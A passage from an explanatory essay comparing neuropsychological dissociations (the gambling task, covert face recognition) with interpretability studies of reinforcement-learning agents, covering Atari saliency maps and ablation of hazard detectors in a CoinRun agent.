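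That is a fair challenge, but Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer in their original paper. An injury could cut the connections from knowledge to both choice and sweating. A patient with this injury would know the facts, choose badly and show no sweating response, even if sweating plays no part in anyone's decisions.

The reply also treated the gap between what the students knew and what they chose as further evidence that knowing is not enough. Maia and McClelland (2005) offered the simpler explanation that people who are unsure about the decks have a reason to keep sampling the ones that look worse. A healthy player can therefore know which deck is best and draw from another. Reinforcement-learning agents explore in the same way during training. An occasional choice that goes against what a system registers is normal, and only a gap larger or more persistent than that in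 healthy controls is evidence of a fault.

### Why the patients kept choosing badly

The order of the cards suggests another explanation. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss, so the bad decks look best at the start and every player has to overcome an early preference for them. Maia and McClelland argue that these patients find it hard to change an established response when the payoffs change. They describe an earlier experiment by Rolls and colleagues in which patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another. When the experimenters swapped the rewards, the patients could report the change but did not adapt their behaviour.

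Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation with a reshuffled version of the gambling task, in which the bad decks no longer had an early advantage. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy controls. A general inability to act on warnings does not easily explain this result, since a patient without somatic markers should fail both versions. Bechara and colleagues maintain that giving up an old response itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. They also point out that patients, like healthy players, leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than healthy players do.

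The reshuffled task suggests that the patients fail to avoid bad decks only when they have an old preference to overcome. The platform agent could have a similar problem if long practice had made running to the right nearly automatic.

The Iowa group tested whether the patients care less about losing, which would mean they were acting on different preferences and not ignoring what they know. In this version of the task, the good decks carried larger immediate losses but even larger wins later. Someone who cared only about winning should have done well, but the patients still did worse than controls. This counts against a simple indifference to losses, though not against every difference in preferences.

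The skin response may not be a signal of danger. In the original task, the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses. Dunn and colleagues describe an experiment by Tomb and others that gave the good decks the larger wins and losses. Healthy players still chose mostly good cards, but their skin conductance rose more before the good decks. The response seems to depend on the size of the stakes at least as much as on the chance of ending up worse off. In another study, of 96 students, only the best-performing third showed larger responses before bad decks, although the middle third also learned the task. A critic's response to a saw may likewise reflect something other than danger.

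The gambling task therefore provides part of the evidence needed to show that someone can register a danger without acting on it. Three patients could say which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, even though better decks were within reach. There is no evidence that their knowledge was available to whatever process selected the card. The patients also reported what they knew every ten draws, so the experiment does not show that they had the relevant facts in mind when they made each choice.

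### Recognising a face without knowing it

Prosopagnosia is the inability to recognise familiar faces, in some cases even those of close family. Patients with a severe form report no sense of having seen a famous face before. Yet in indirect tests, some of these patients respond differently to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, an effect psychologists call covert recognition.

In the most widely used test, the researcher teaches the patient a name for each face, sometimes the person's real name and sometimes a wrong one. Some patients learn the real names more easily, even though they cannot say whose faces they are looking at.

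*Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for "Covert Recognition" in Prosopagnosia* (1992) gives two possible explanations for this finding. The patient's recognition system may work normally but be inaccessible to awareness, or it may be impaired but retain enough function to speed up learning.

Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested the second reading by building a simple neural network that recognised faces and then damaging the parts that handled visual processing. The damaged network showed covert recognition in three quite different tasks, even though it had no separate awareness module that the damage could have disconnected.

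As an invented example, suppose that the network produces a name only when the unit for that name reaches an activation of 0.5, and that damage reduces the unit's response to a familiar face from 0.8 to 0.3. The network can no longer name the face, but relearning the correct name requires a gain of only 0.2, while learning a wrong name from zero requires 0.5. A related clue that adds 0.2 would also bring the correct name to the threshold. The indirect tests, relearning and cueing, are therefore more sensitive than naming to the same weakened response.

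This is the resource explanation again, now in a working network, and it applies directly to a critic and an actor that share a trunk. A faint representation of a saw might noticeably lower the critic's value estimate but raise the actor's score for jumping too little to change the agent's usual action. The agent would then register the saw only weakly, and a stronger signal might well make it jump.

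Other damage can produce a similar pattern. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues (1991) changed a single set of connections in a different model of face recognition. The model then behaved much like the patient PH in tests of priming (where one face or name speeds up the response to a related one) and interference. In their account, the damage leaves stored descriptions of faces intact but weakens the links between those descriptions and knowledge about people. Farah and colleagues placed the damage in visual processing itself. Both models reproduce covert recognition, so the patients' behaviour alone does not show where the damage is.

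Brain recordings have not settled the matter either. Patient FE could not reliably say whether two photographs with different expressions showed the same person, but FE's brain responses distinguished matching from mismatching pairs as quickly as those of healthy people. The researchers took this to mean that early face perception was normal, which would count against Farah's model. Stone and Valentine (2003), in *Perspectives on Prosopagnosia and models of face recognition*, noted that one early component of FE's brain response was unusually large, so early perception may not have been normal.

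Stone and Valentine also questioned whether overt recognition was really absent, since researchers had often described such patients as performing at chance. They collected the scores of ten severely affected patients on a direct test, in which the patient sees two faces and picks the familiar one. Nine of the ten scored above 50%, and the average was 55.5%, a small but statistically significant improvement over guessing. Much of that difference came from one patient who scored 75%; the other nine averaged about 53%.

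Individual tests were far too short to detect such a small effect. FE got 10 of 16 pairs right, and another patient, Emma, got 19 of 36. If a patient's true rate of correct answers were 55.5%, a researcher would need roughly 500 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing. Scoring at chance on 16 or 36 pairs is therefore weak evidence that the patient retains nothing that could guide a direct answer.

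The wording of the question can also matter. In an experiment that Stone and Valentine describe, a patient studied some unfamiliar faces and then saw each one next to a new face. When asked which face they had studied, the patient was right 53% of the time. When asked which face they preferred, the patient chose the studied one about 70% of the time. Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton (2023), in *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia*, also note that patients can sometimes recognise faces openly when they see several people from one category together, such as actors or politicians.

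Stone and Valentine point out that Farah's model does not clearly explain above-chance performance on the direct test. The network might in principle detect a familiar face by settling into a stable state sooner, but at levels of damage where other covert effects persisted, it took about as long to settle for familiar faces as for unfamiliar ones. The simulation shows that damage to a single system can produce a dissociation between overt and covert recognition, but not that this happens in patients.

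### Double dissociations without separate systems

A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource of the kind described earlier, but it does not show that the brain has a separate system for each task. David Plaut demonstrated this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using a network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. Some damage made the network worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, and other damage did the reverse, even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word.

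The difference came from how the network had learned to use its connections. One set led from the written word to its meaning, and another corrected errors in the meaning once it had begun to form. Both sets helped with both kinds of word, but abstract words depended more on the first. Concrete words have richer meanings, with more features that support one another, so they benefited more from the correction and were more impaired by severe damage to the second set.

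Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same place, which differed only in which connections were randomly removed. Some produced patterns quite unlike the average. Someone who studied only the most striking cases could mistake this random variation for evidence of separate systems. Neuropsychologists often rely on single patients and cannot repeat the injury, so they cannot easily check for this.

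Stone and Valentine give an example from face recognition. Some patients handle unfamiliar faces fairly well and familiar ones badly, and others show the opposite pattern, but one system with two vulnerable stages is enough to explain both. Researchers usually test unfamiliar faces by asking patients to match photographs or to remember a face for an hour or two, while tests of familiar faces rely on memories that are years old. Damage to long-term storage would therefore mainly affect familiar faces, and damage that blurs perception would mainly affect unfamiliar ones, because people can recognise a familiar face even in a very poor photograph.

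John Dunn and Kim Kirsner made the more general objection in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (1988) that even a single underlying quantity can produce a double dissociation if it raises one score and lowers the other. Suppose, again with invented scores, people look at pictures and say whether each shows a danger.

| | Dangers identified | Harmless objects identified |
|---|---|---|
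| Patient C, who nearly always says "danger" | 95% | 40% |
| Patient D, who hardly ever says it | 40% | 95% |
| Healthy people, rested | 85% | 85% |
| Healthy people, short of sleep | 60% | 60% |

Patients C and D show a double dissociation, but they may differ only in how readily they say "danger". The rested group fits the same explanation, with a readiness between theirs. Across these three rows, one score rises as the other falls.

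The sleep-deprived group does not fit, because both its scores are lower than the rested group's. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a reversed association, in which two scores move in opposite directions across some conditions and in the same direction across others. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each score always rises, or always falls, as that quantity increases. A second quantity, such as alertness, must also be involved here, but this does not show that the brain has separate systems for danger and safety.

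### From patients to artificial agents

In a network, researchers can use ablation instead of relying on injuries. They can choose exactly what to remove, restore it afterwards and repeat the procedure with hundreds of random variations, so Plaut's worry about unrepresentative lesions is much easier to address than it is in patients. A later section covers an experiment that removed a platform-game agent's hazard detectors.

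Ablation still raises a problem that neuropsychologists know well, because damaging one part of a system can change how the other parts work. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, criticises the "locality" assumption that the undamaged parts of a brain go on working as before. In a network that passes information in one direction only, this assumption holds for the layers before the damage but not for those after it, which receive altered inputs.

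The two tasks are the critic's value estimate and the actor's choice, measured on the same frames. Networks have an advantage here because a researcher can read the action probabilities directly and detect small responses. If a saw raises the probability of jumping from 0.10 to 0.14, someone who only watches 20 attempts will see two or three jumps in either case and may conclude that the actor does not respond.

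Making the two tasks equally demanding is harder with an agent. A clinician can adjust two tests until healthy people find them about equally difficult. The researcher needs different benchmarks for the actor's and critic's outputs, because a saw that the agent reliably jumps over hardly changes an accurate critic's estimate.

The ablated network can be compared with several controls. One is the same network before ablation, which corresponds to the patient before the injury, a comparison neurologists can rarely make. Another is a network with an equal number of randomly chosen components removed, which corresponds to patients with injuries elsewhere in the brain. The Iowa group tested 35 patients with damage towards the back or sides of the brain and found no impairment on the gambling task. Copies of the agent trained from different random starting points correspond to other healthy people.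 The experiment also needs frames without a saw, since an agent that jumps all the time would avoid saws without detecting any.

Deleting the value head of an ordinary actor-critic agent leaves every action unchanged, so one half of a double dissociation is trivial to produce. A similar result in a patient would be evidence of how the brain is organised, but in the agent it only confirms that the two heads are separate, which its designers already knew. The useful lesions are in the shared trunk, where they can test whether the same representation of the saw reaches both heads.

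The comparison with patients does not hold when nobody has damaged the agent. A patient's injury gives a reason to think that the patient once acted on what they knew and has lost that ability. An undamaged agent that runs into a saw may never have learned to jump over one, and training may have produced the difference between its critic and its actor. Comparing the agent with other copies shows whether it is unusual, but they may all have the same fault.

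A relearning test could partly substitute for the missing lesion. A researcher could freeze the trunk, retrain only the policy head to jump at saws, and compare how many examples this takes with how many the head needs to learn a response to an arbitrary new object. If the head needed fewer examples for saws, that would suggest the trunk already carried usable information about them. As with the patients who relearned names, this result would not show how strong that information was, or that the original policy head had ever used it.

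## Atari agents: maps of what the actor and the critic respond to

A researcher can hide part of the picture an agent receives instead of damaging the agent itself. If hiding a hazard changes the critic's output but not the actor's, only the critic was responding to what was hidden. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to draw two maps of the same video-game frame, one showing what the actor responds to and the other what the critic responds to. The paper is an early direct comparison of the two in actor-critic agents, and one of its examples, from Ms. Pac-Man, comes close to the case of an ignored danger.

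### Blurring one patch at a time

The agents learned with A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm that trains many copies of an agent in parallel. Their actor and critic share everything except the last layer. Layers of image filters process each frame, shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, and feed an LSTM, a layer of 256 units that carries information from one frame to the next. The last layer takes those units as input and has n + 1 outputs, where n is the number of actions. The first n are logits, the scores that softmax turns into action probabilities, and the last is the value estimate.

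The method, called perturbation saliency, changes a small part of the input and measures how much each output moves. To test the location (i, j), the researchers replace the current frame I with

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · A,

where A is a blurred copy of the frame, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades towards 0 over the next 10 to 15 pixels. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, makes its exact position uncertain. Covering it with a grey square would also hide it, but the network might respond to the square. The scores for the actor and the critic are

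S_π = ½ ‖logits(I) − logits(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²,

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all n logits. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 blurred copies of the frame and produces two maps, which the researchers drew in blue for the actor and red for the critic.

These formulas have limitations for finding hazards. Squaring removes the sign, so a ghost that lowers the value estimate by 2 and a cherry that raises it by 2 both score 2. The method blurs only the latest frame, so the LSTM may still supply an object's position from earlier frames, and the object may look unimportant as a result. S_π also counts changes that don't affect behaviour. If a blur adds 1 to each of six logits, S_π is 3, although the action probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change would remove this error.

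### What the maps showed

The two maps often highlighted different things. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted one alien while the critic's was still bright around an alien that the agent had just shot. The critic's map highlighted the new target only when the agent fired at it, shortly before the reward arrived. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the critic's map was fairly dim until the agent began to dig a tunnel through the wall. It then stayed bright at the tunnel's location for about 70 frames.

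Only the actor makes decisions in an A3C agent, although Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the actor and critic "make decisions for very different reasons". The two should respond to different things even in a healthy agent. In Space Invaders, the actor responded before the critic did, which is the reverse of the order expected if the critic registered a danger that the actor ignored. One plausible reason is that the choice of target affects the next move but hardly changes the expected reward, because shooting another alien would have earned similar points.

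Both maps tended to highlight the area above the player's ship, which is the observation most relevant to danger in these strong agents. The researchers suggest the agent may be checking for enemy fire or for a clear shot. Either way, the example shows no difference between what the actor and the critic respond to.

To check that the maps reflect what an agent uses, the researchers built agents that cheat. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to encode an expert agent's most probable move, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints and had to learn from the game itself. Both kinds reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The difference was obvious in the maps, because the cheating agents' maps centred on the hint pixels.

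The maps also helped students judge which agent had the more robust strategy. Thirty-one students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, and the share who correctly chose the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1% once they saw the maps.

As Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, this was the only case in which the researchers verified a map, and they had inserted the feature themselves. The agents also learned by copying an expert's moves, so the experiment checks the actor's map but provides little evidence about the critic's.

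### Ms. Pac-Man and the missing map

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and loses a life when a ghost catches her. Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent's policy did not track the ghosts. They attributed this to the agent receiving zero reward when a ghost catches it, which gives it no direct penalty to learn from.

But even without a penalty, being caught reduces the agent's return, because it loses rewards it would otherwise have collected. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 points per step and discounts at γ = 0.99, which gives a value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If it collects no pellets for 30 steps after being caught, the value just before capture is 10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4. On its last life, the value is 0. An accurate critic's estimate should therefore fall as capture becomes likely, and an action that escapes the ghost should have a positive advantage. The agent could still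 learn to avoid ghosts without a penalty, but the training signal is weaker and learning is slower.

The example is evidence that the actor does not respond to the ghosts. The published figure omits the critic's map, so it gives no evidence about whether the critic responds to them.

If the critic's map had highlighted the ghosts, this would be one of the published cases closest to an agent registering a danger but ignoring it. The actor and critic read the same 256 units, so the actor would have had access to the information too. A researcher would still need to rule out other explanations. The player can eat ghosts for points at certain times, and the map's score has no sign, so a highlighted ghost could have raised the critic's value estimate. The danger might also have been unavoidable. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) quotes a description of another Ms. Pac-Man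 agent whose map highlighted every ghost as they closed in from all sides, leaving no escape route.

If the critic's map had been as dark around the ghosts as the actor's, the simplest explanation would be that the network had not learned that ghosts matter. An agent seems to have had a similar gap in its learning in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. In another example that Atrey and colleagues quote, researchers generated screens that the agent would rate highly for each action. Many showed the oxygen nearly gone, even for actions other than going up, which suggested that the agent had not learned why it should surface. When the researchers let the agent play, suffocation was its main cause of death. A dark critic's map in Ms. Pac-Man would be weaker evidence of such a gap, because the LSTM might remember where the ghosts were. Probing the 256 units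 for the ghosts' positions would help show whether it does.

The critic's map might also have highlighted a ghost only in the last few frames before capture, perhaps too late for any move to help. Distinguishing this from a useful warning requires maps of the ghost's whole approach and a test of when escape was still possible.

Producing the missing map would take little extra code. One setting in the notebook that accompanies the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, 2017), switches between the two maps. But the project's code page, *visualize atari* (Greydanus, 2017), lists trained models only for the strong and cheating agents. Anyone without the original Ms. Pac-Man agent would have to train another, which might not have the same fault.

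### Why the two maps have no common scale

Even with both maps, a researcher could not simply compare their brightness. Suppose that blurring a ghost changes the logits for the four directions by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, and raises the value estimate from 18 to 20. Then

S_π = ½ (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.10

S_V = ½ × 2² = 2.

The critic appears to be 20 times as sensitive as the actor. If each pellet had been worth 1 point instead of 10, and the agent had learned to play the same way, the value estimate would rise from 1.8 to 2.0 and S_V would be 0.02, a fifth of S_π. Changing the unit of reward would therefore reverse the comparison without changing the agent's behaviour.

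For one Breakout frame, Greydanus multiplies the actor's map by a "fudge factor" of 200 and the critic's by 100 before drawing them. Such factors make both maps visible, but because of them, a brighter red patch in the published images does not show a stronger response than a duller blue one.

One workable solution is to compare each change with how much that output normally varies:

1. Record the value estimate and the logits on, say, 1,000 frames of ordinary play, subtracting each frame's average logit from its logits.
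2. Calculate the standard deviation of the value estimate, and the corresponding spread of the logits (the root-mean-square distance from their average over all frames).
3. Divide the change that each blur causes by the spread of the same output, using the unsquared change.

If the value estimate in the example has a standard deviation of 4, its change of 2 becomes 2 / 4 = 0.50 after normalising. The size of the change in the logits is √0.20 ≈ 0.45, so if their spread is 1.5, the normalised change is 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.30. With pellets worth 1 point, the critic's normalised change is 0.2 / 0.4, which is still 0.50. By this measure, the critic is somewhat more sensitive to the ghost than the actor is, whatever the unit of reward.

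This makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't show that either response is the right size. An actor that almost always makes the same move has a small spread, so even a trivial change can look large. The researcher should also report how much the probability of choosing an escape move changes. In the example, if all four directions are equally likely with the ghost visible, the blur raises the probability of the most favoured direction from 25% to 33%.

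Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, had a related problem with an agent that estimates action values. On Pac-Man, its estimates were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, which made averages unreliable. Dividing by the estimate for the original frame reduced the standard deviation of their test scores from 5.16–10.17 to 1.14–2.06. For advantages, the same division roughly doubled or tripled the standard deviation. A normalisation that suits the critic's output may therefore work poorly for the actor's.

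### Moving the enemies to test the map

A map suggests what an agent responds to, but researchers often treat it as an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that 11 papers drew from such maps. Forty offered a reason for the agent's behaviour, and only three, or 7%, had further experimental support. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The claim that an agent sees a ghost but ignores it would be just as vague without a stated test.

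They then tested several claims on agents trained by A2C, a close relative of A3C, by changing the game itself and redrawing the maps. This avoids a weakness of blurring, which can produce images the game would never show. In Breakout, the map was bright around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the brightness did not reliably follow it. The earlier pattern depended on the tunnel's position, so it could not support a general claim about tunnels.

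The researchers next tested an agent on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. These changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. For the blur method, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between −0.10 and −0.02. The agent's play therefore depended on the score, but the map was almost no help in predicting when altering the score would harm that play.

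The test closest to the hazard question concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed brighter on the maps when they were near the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the blur method showed a modest relationship of this kind for all five enemies, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero for four of them and −0.13 for the fifth. Most of the original pattern may have come from something that tends to accompany a nearby enemy in ordinary play, such as the player's position in the maze.

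This result may mean that the agent responded little to distance, or that the map measured its response badly. The published correlations also give a single figure for each enemy, with no separate results for the actor and the critic. A researcher could apply the same procedure to Ms. Pac-Man by moving a ghost closer while keeping everything else fixed, and could record the value estimate and the probability of turning away without using a map.

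### Later benchmarks

Huber and colleagues tested five methods of drawing such maps, including the blur method, on 1,000 frames from each of four Atari games. They replaced the weights of the agent's last layer with random numbers, which should greatly change any map that reflects how the agent chooses. The blur method's maps changed relatively little. When they scored only the change in the output for the chosen action, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, the maps depended much more on those weights. The original formula seems to pick up general disturbance in the outputs as well as changes that matter for the choice.

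They also started with a fully hidden screen and uncovered the pixels that each map ranked highest, 84 at a time. A good map should quickly restore the agent's original output. They measured this separately for the estimated value and for the advantage of the chosen action, which correspond roughly to the concerns of a critic and an actor. These are the average scores on Pac-Man when black pixels hid the screen:

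| Method | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring patches (Greydanus and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Blacking out patches | 3.08 | 1.23 |
| SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The blur method did only slightly better than a random map. The comparison favours the other two methods because they also used black patches to draw their maps. But when random noise hid the screen instead, the blur method scored 0.75 for value, below the random map's 0.85. Blacking out patches worked best for value and SARFA worked best for advantage, so an actor's map and a critic's could differ partly because the method suits one output better than the other.

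*Why the Agent Made that Decision*, a 2025 benchmark by Zuo, Khan and colleagues, tested whether an agent would still choose the same action if it saw only the parts of the screen that a map highlights. On Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose the same action 46.1% of the time with the blur method's maps and 98.7% of the time with maps from VisionMask, which the paper introduces. The blur method's rate ranged from 16.9% on Super Mario Bros. to 92.7% on a driving simulator. VisionMask has an advantage in this test because it trains a second network to find regions that preserve the agent's choice. It explains only actions, so it produces no map of what the critic responds to.

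Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of these problems by adding up each object's saliency over many frames and checking the results against behaviour. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, two algorithms that learn action values, and about 20% for the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the play of DQN and QR-DQN but barely affected A2C and PPO. Changing the score display and the wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the four.

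Shares like these have no units, so they are another way to avoid the scale problem. For example, a researcher could report that ghosts account for 30% of the critic's total response and 2% of the actor's. Beylier and colleagues tracked ghosts, among other objects, in Ms. Pac-Man, but they calculated each profile from the last layer that the actor and critic share, so their figures do not separate the actor's response from the critic's.

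None of these benchmarks has a known correct answer about why the agent acted as it did. Maier and colleagues took a step towards one by building two versions of the Atari console that reproduce all 64 supported games exactly and let researchers trace how the machine's memory influences the picture. They have demonstrated this tracing on the path from the joystick to the screen, but have not yet used it to score maps of trained agents. Tracing the console would also leave the agent's own network unexplained. To find out which internal units respond to a hazard, and whether the actor needs them, researchers must apply attribution through the network's hidden layers and then remove the units it identifies.

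## A platform-game agent with its hazard detectors removed

In 2020, researchers took both steps with an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game much like the invented one in the earlier sections. They traced the critic's value estimate back to internal units that respond to saws and enemies, cut those units off from the rest of the network, and counted how many more levels the agent failed. The results are strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on these detectors. Because the edit affects both the actor and the critic, the results do not separate the two, but a similar edit to the network's last layer could.

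### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have never seen. A program generates each level at random. The player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between, such as stationary saws and moving enemies, that kill the player on contact. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the player collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

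The 2020 agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at each step, with the player at the centre. Two small squares in the top left corner show the player's speed. The image passes through five convolutional layers, which are banks of image filters, and then through two ordinary layers of 256 and 512 units. The last layer computes one value estimate and nine action scores, or logits, all from the same 512 units. Three of the nine actions do nothing. The network has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current image. After about two billion steps of PPO training, the agent failed fewer than 1% of levels.

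If the coin counts as 1 point and the discount factor is 0.999, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the coin, reduced slightly for every step the agent takes to get there. A saw can therefore lower an accurate value estimate either by making death more likely or by making the agent wait.

### Tracing the value estimate to a saw detector

The researchers worked on the third convolutional layer, where they could most easily recognise what the units responded to. This layer has 32 channels, each applying one filter across the whole image, so there are 32 activations at every position.

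To find the activations that mattered to the critic, they used integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. They applied it to the hidden layer instead of the image, with all activations at zero as the baseline. If F is the function that the later layers compute from the activations a, the share of the value estimate that belongs to activation i is

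aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα,

where α runs from 0, with every activation off, to 1, with every activation at its actual strength. The shares add up to F(a) − F(0). In practice, the researchers averaged the gradient at ten points along the path.

Suppose the value estimate falls steadily by 0.40 as a saw activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by the activation would attribute none of the fall to the saw. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is −0.40 for the first half and 0 for the second, which averages −0.20. Multiplying that average by 2 correctly attributes the full −0.40 to the saw.

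Integrated gradients is less informative when features interact. Suppose that a saw costs 0.40 only if an enemy also occupies the landing spot. The method gives each −0.20, although removing either one would restore the full 0.40. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that it does not address such interactions. It also argues that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain reasonable conditions, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that the method is unique under other sets of conditions. Those proofs make the method less arbitrary, but they do not show what removing a unit will do.

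The researchers computed the shares for a few thousand images and then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds a few channel combinations from which one can approximately rebuild all the shares. Each combination is a direction, v, of 32 numbers. To label a direction, they looked at the image patches where it was most active. One direction responded to saws, another to coins and a third to enemies moving left. A fourth responded to anything moving right, including the player.

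This search used only the critic's output, so it could have found a saw detector that the actor never used. A negative share also did not prove that the critic treated an object as dangerous. In one image, the saw direction had a positive share at one position and a negative share right next to it. The researchers suspected that this happens when features tend to appear together. For example, if the end of a level should raise the value by 0.02, the network could add 0.01 for the coin and 0.01 for the long wall beside it, or add 0.03 for the coin and subtract 0.01 for the wall.

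The approach also depended on varied training. An agent trained on only 100 levels had features that responded mainly to irrelevant background objects, and it completed fewer than 65% of new levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99%, and most of their features were recognisable.

### Removing the detectors

To blind the agent to saws, the researchers used the projection matrix

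P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and v is the saw direction. Multiplying a set of activations by P removes the part that lies along v and keeps the rest. If there were three channels and v were (1, 0, 0), activations of (3, 5, 2) would become (0, 5, 2). The researchers built P into the weights of the next convolutional layer, so that nothing along v could pass through. Because each direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

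They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it. The figures are percentages of all levels:

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

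Removing the saw direction made deaths by saw about 34 times as common, with no measurable effect on other deaths. The researchers had found this direction through the critic, but the actor must have been using it too, so the same representation of saws affected the outputs of both in the unedited agent.

The last row shows how often a completely blind agent would die. Invisible saws added 32.20 − 0.37 = 31.83 percentage points to the death rate, and the edit added 12.76 − 0.37 = 12.39. The edit therefore had 12.39 / 31.83, or about 39%, of the effect of complete blindness. This share is measured per level rather than per saw, but the difference is probably small. If every level had three equally dangerous saws, the share per saw would be about 36%.

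The remaining 61% means that the network could detect saws in other ways. Because no connections skip a layer, this information must also have passed through the third convolutional layer, in directions other than v. The researchers found at least one candidate when they factorised the activations themselves into 16 directions, of which one responded to saws and another to either saws or platforms. Repeating the edit raised the blindness to about 50%, but going further damaged the agent's other abilities. Removing one detector therefore does not show that a network has no information about a hazard. If an edit like this one removed a critic's response to saws, the trunk might still carry enough information for the actor to jump.

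The enemy edit worked similarly. Deaths by left-moving enemies became about 29 times as common, while deaths by saw stayed the same. Deaths by right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, perhaps partly because enemies can turn round. The researchers did not report a test with invisible enemies, so there is no way to calculate how blind this agent was.

Together, the two edits form a double dissociation between detecting saws and detecting enemies. But both edits change the part of the network that the actor and critic share, so neither shows that one output can respond to a hazard while the other does not.

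### A saw that was not there

The researchers also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one such moment, the value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single frame, but the agent's behaviour did not change. The saw detector had responded to the player, who was drawn in grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real saw was also on the screen, but most of the drop came from the false detection.

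In an accurate critic, a drop this large would correspond to a new 10% risk of death or a delay of about 100 steps. But the saw that the detector responded to did not exist, so the actor was not ignoring a real danger. It remains open whether the actor would have ignored the same signal if a real saw had caused it.

The false alarm may have been too brief to change the agent's behavior. Since the network has no memory, a signal that lasts one frame can influence only one action, and the actor may have become more likely to jump without jumping. The false saw's position, which overlapped the player's, could also explain the result. A real saw there would already have ended the level, so training could not have taught the actor to escape it.

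A longer-lasting error can affect behaviour. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft and normally begins by chopping down a tree. When they made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, the agent attacked the villager as if it were a tree trunk. In roughly 30% of episodes it killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches.

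To find out whether the CoinRun actor responded, a researcher could redraw the same frame with the player in beige or green, which the game also uses. If the value estimate returned to about 94% and the action probabilities stayed the same, only the critic had responded to the false saw. If the probabilities also changed, the actor had responded too, but not for long enough to change what the agent did.

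In one of the failures the researchers examined, a moving enemy hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. If the critic's estimate fell at that point, the drop would be a correct response to a danger that no available action could escape.

### What later ablations have measured

Later experiments have also edited the internals of game agents, but they have mostly measured behaviour without comparing it with the critic's output. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze and found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze, then checked the agent's most probable action at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. That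 action changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

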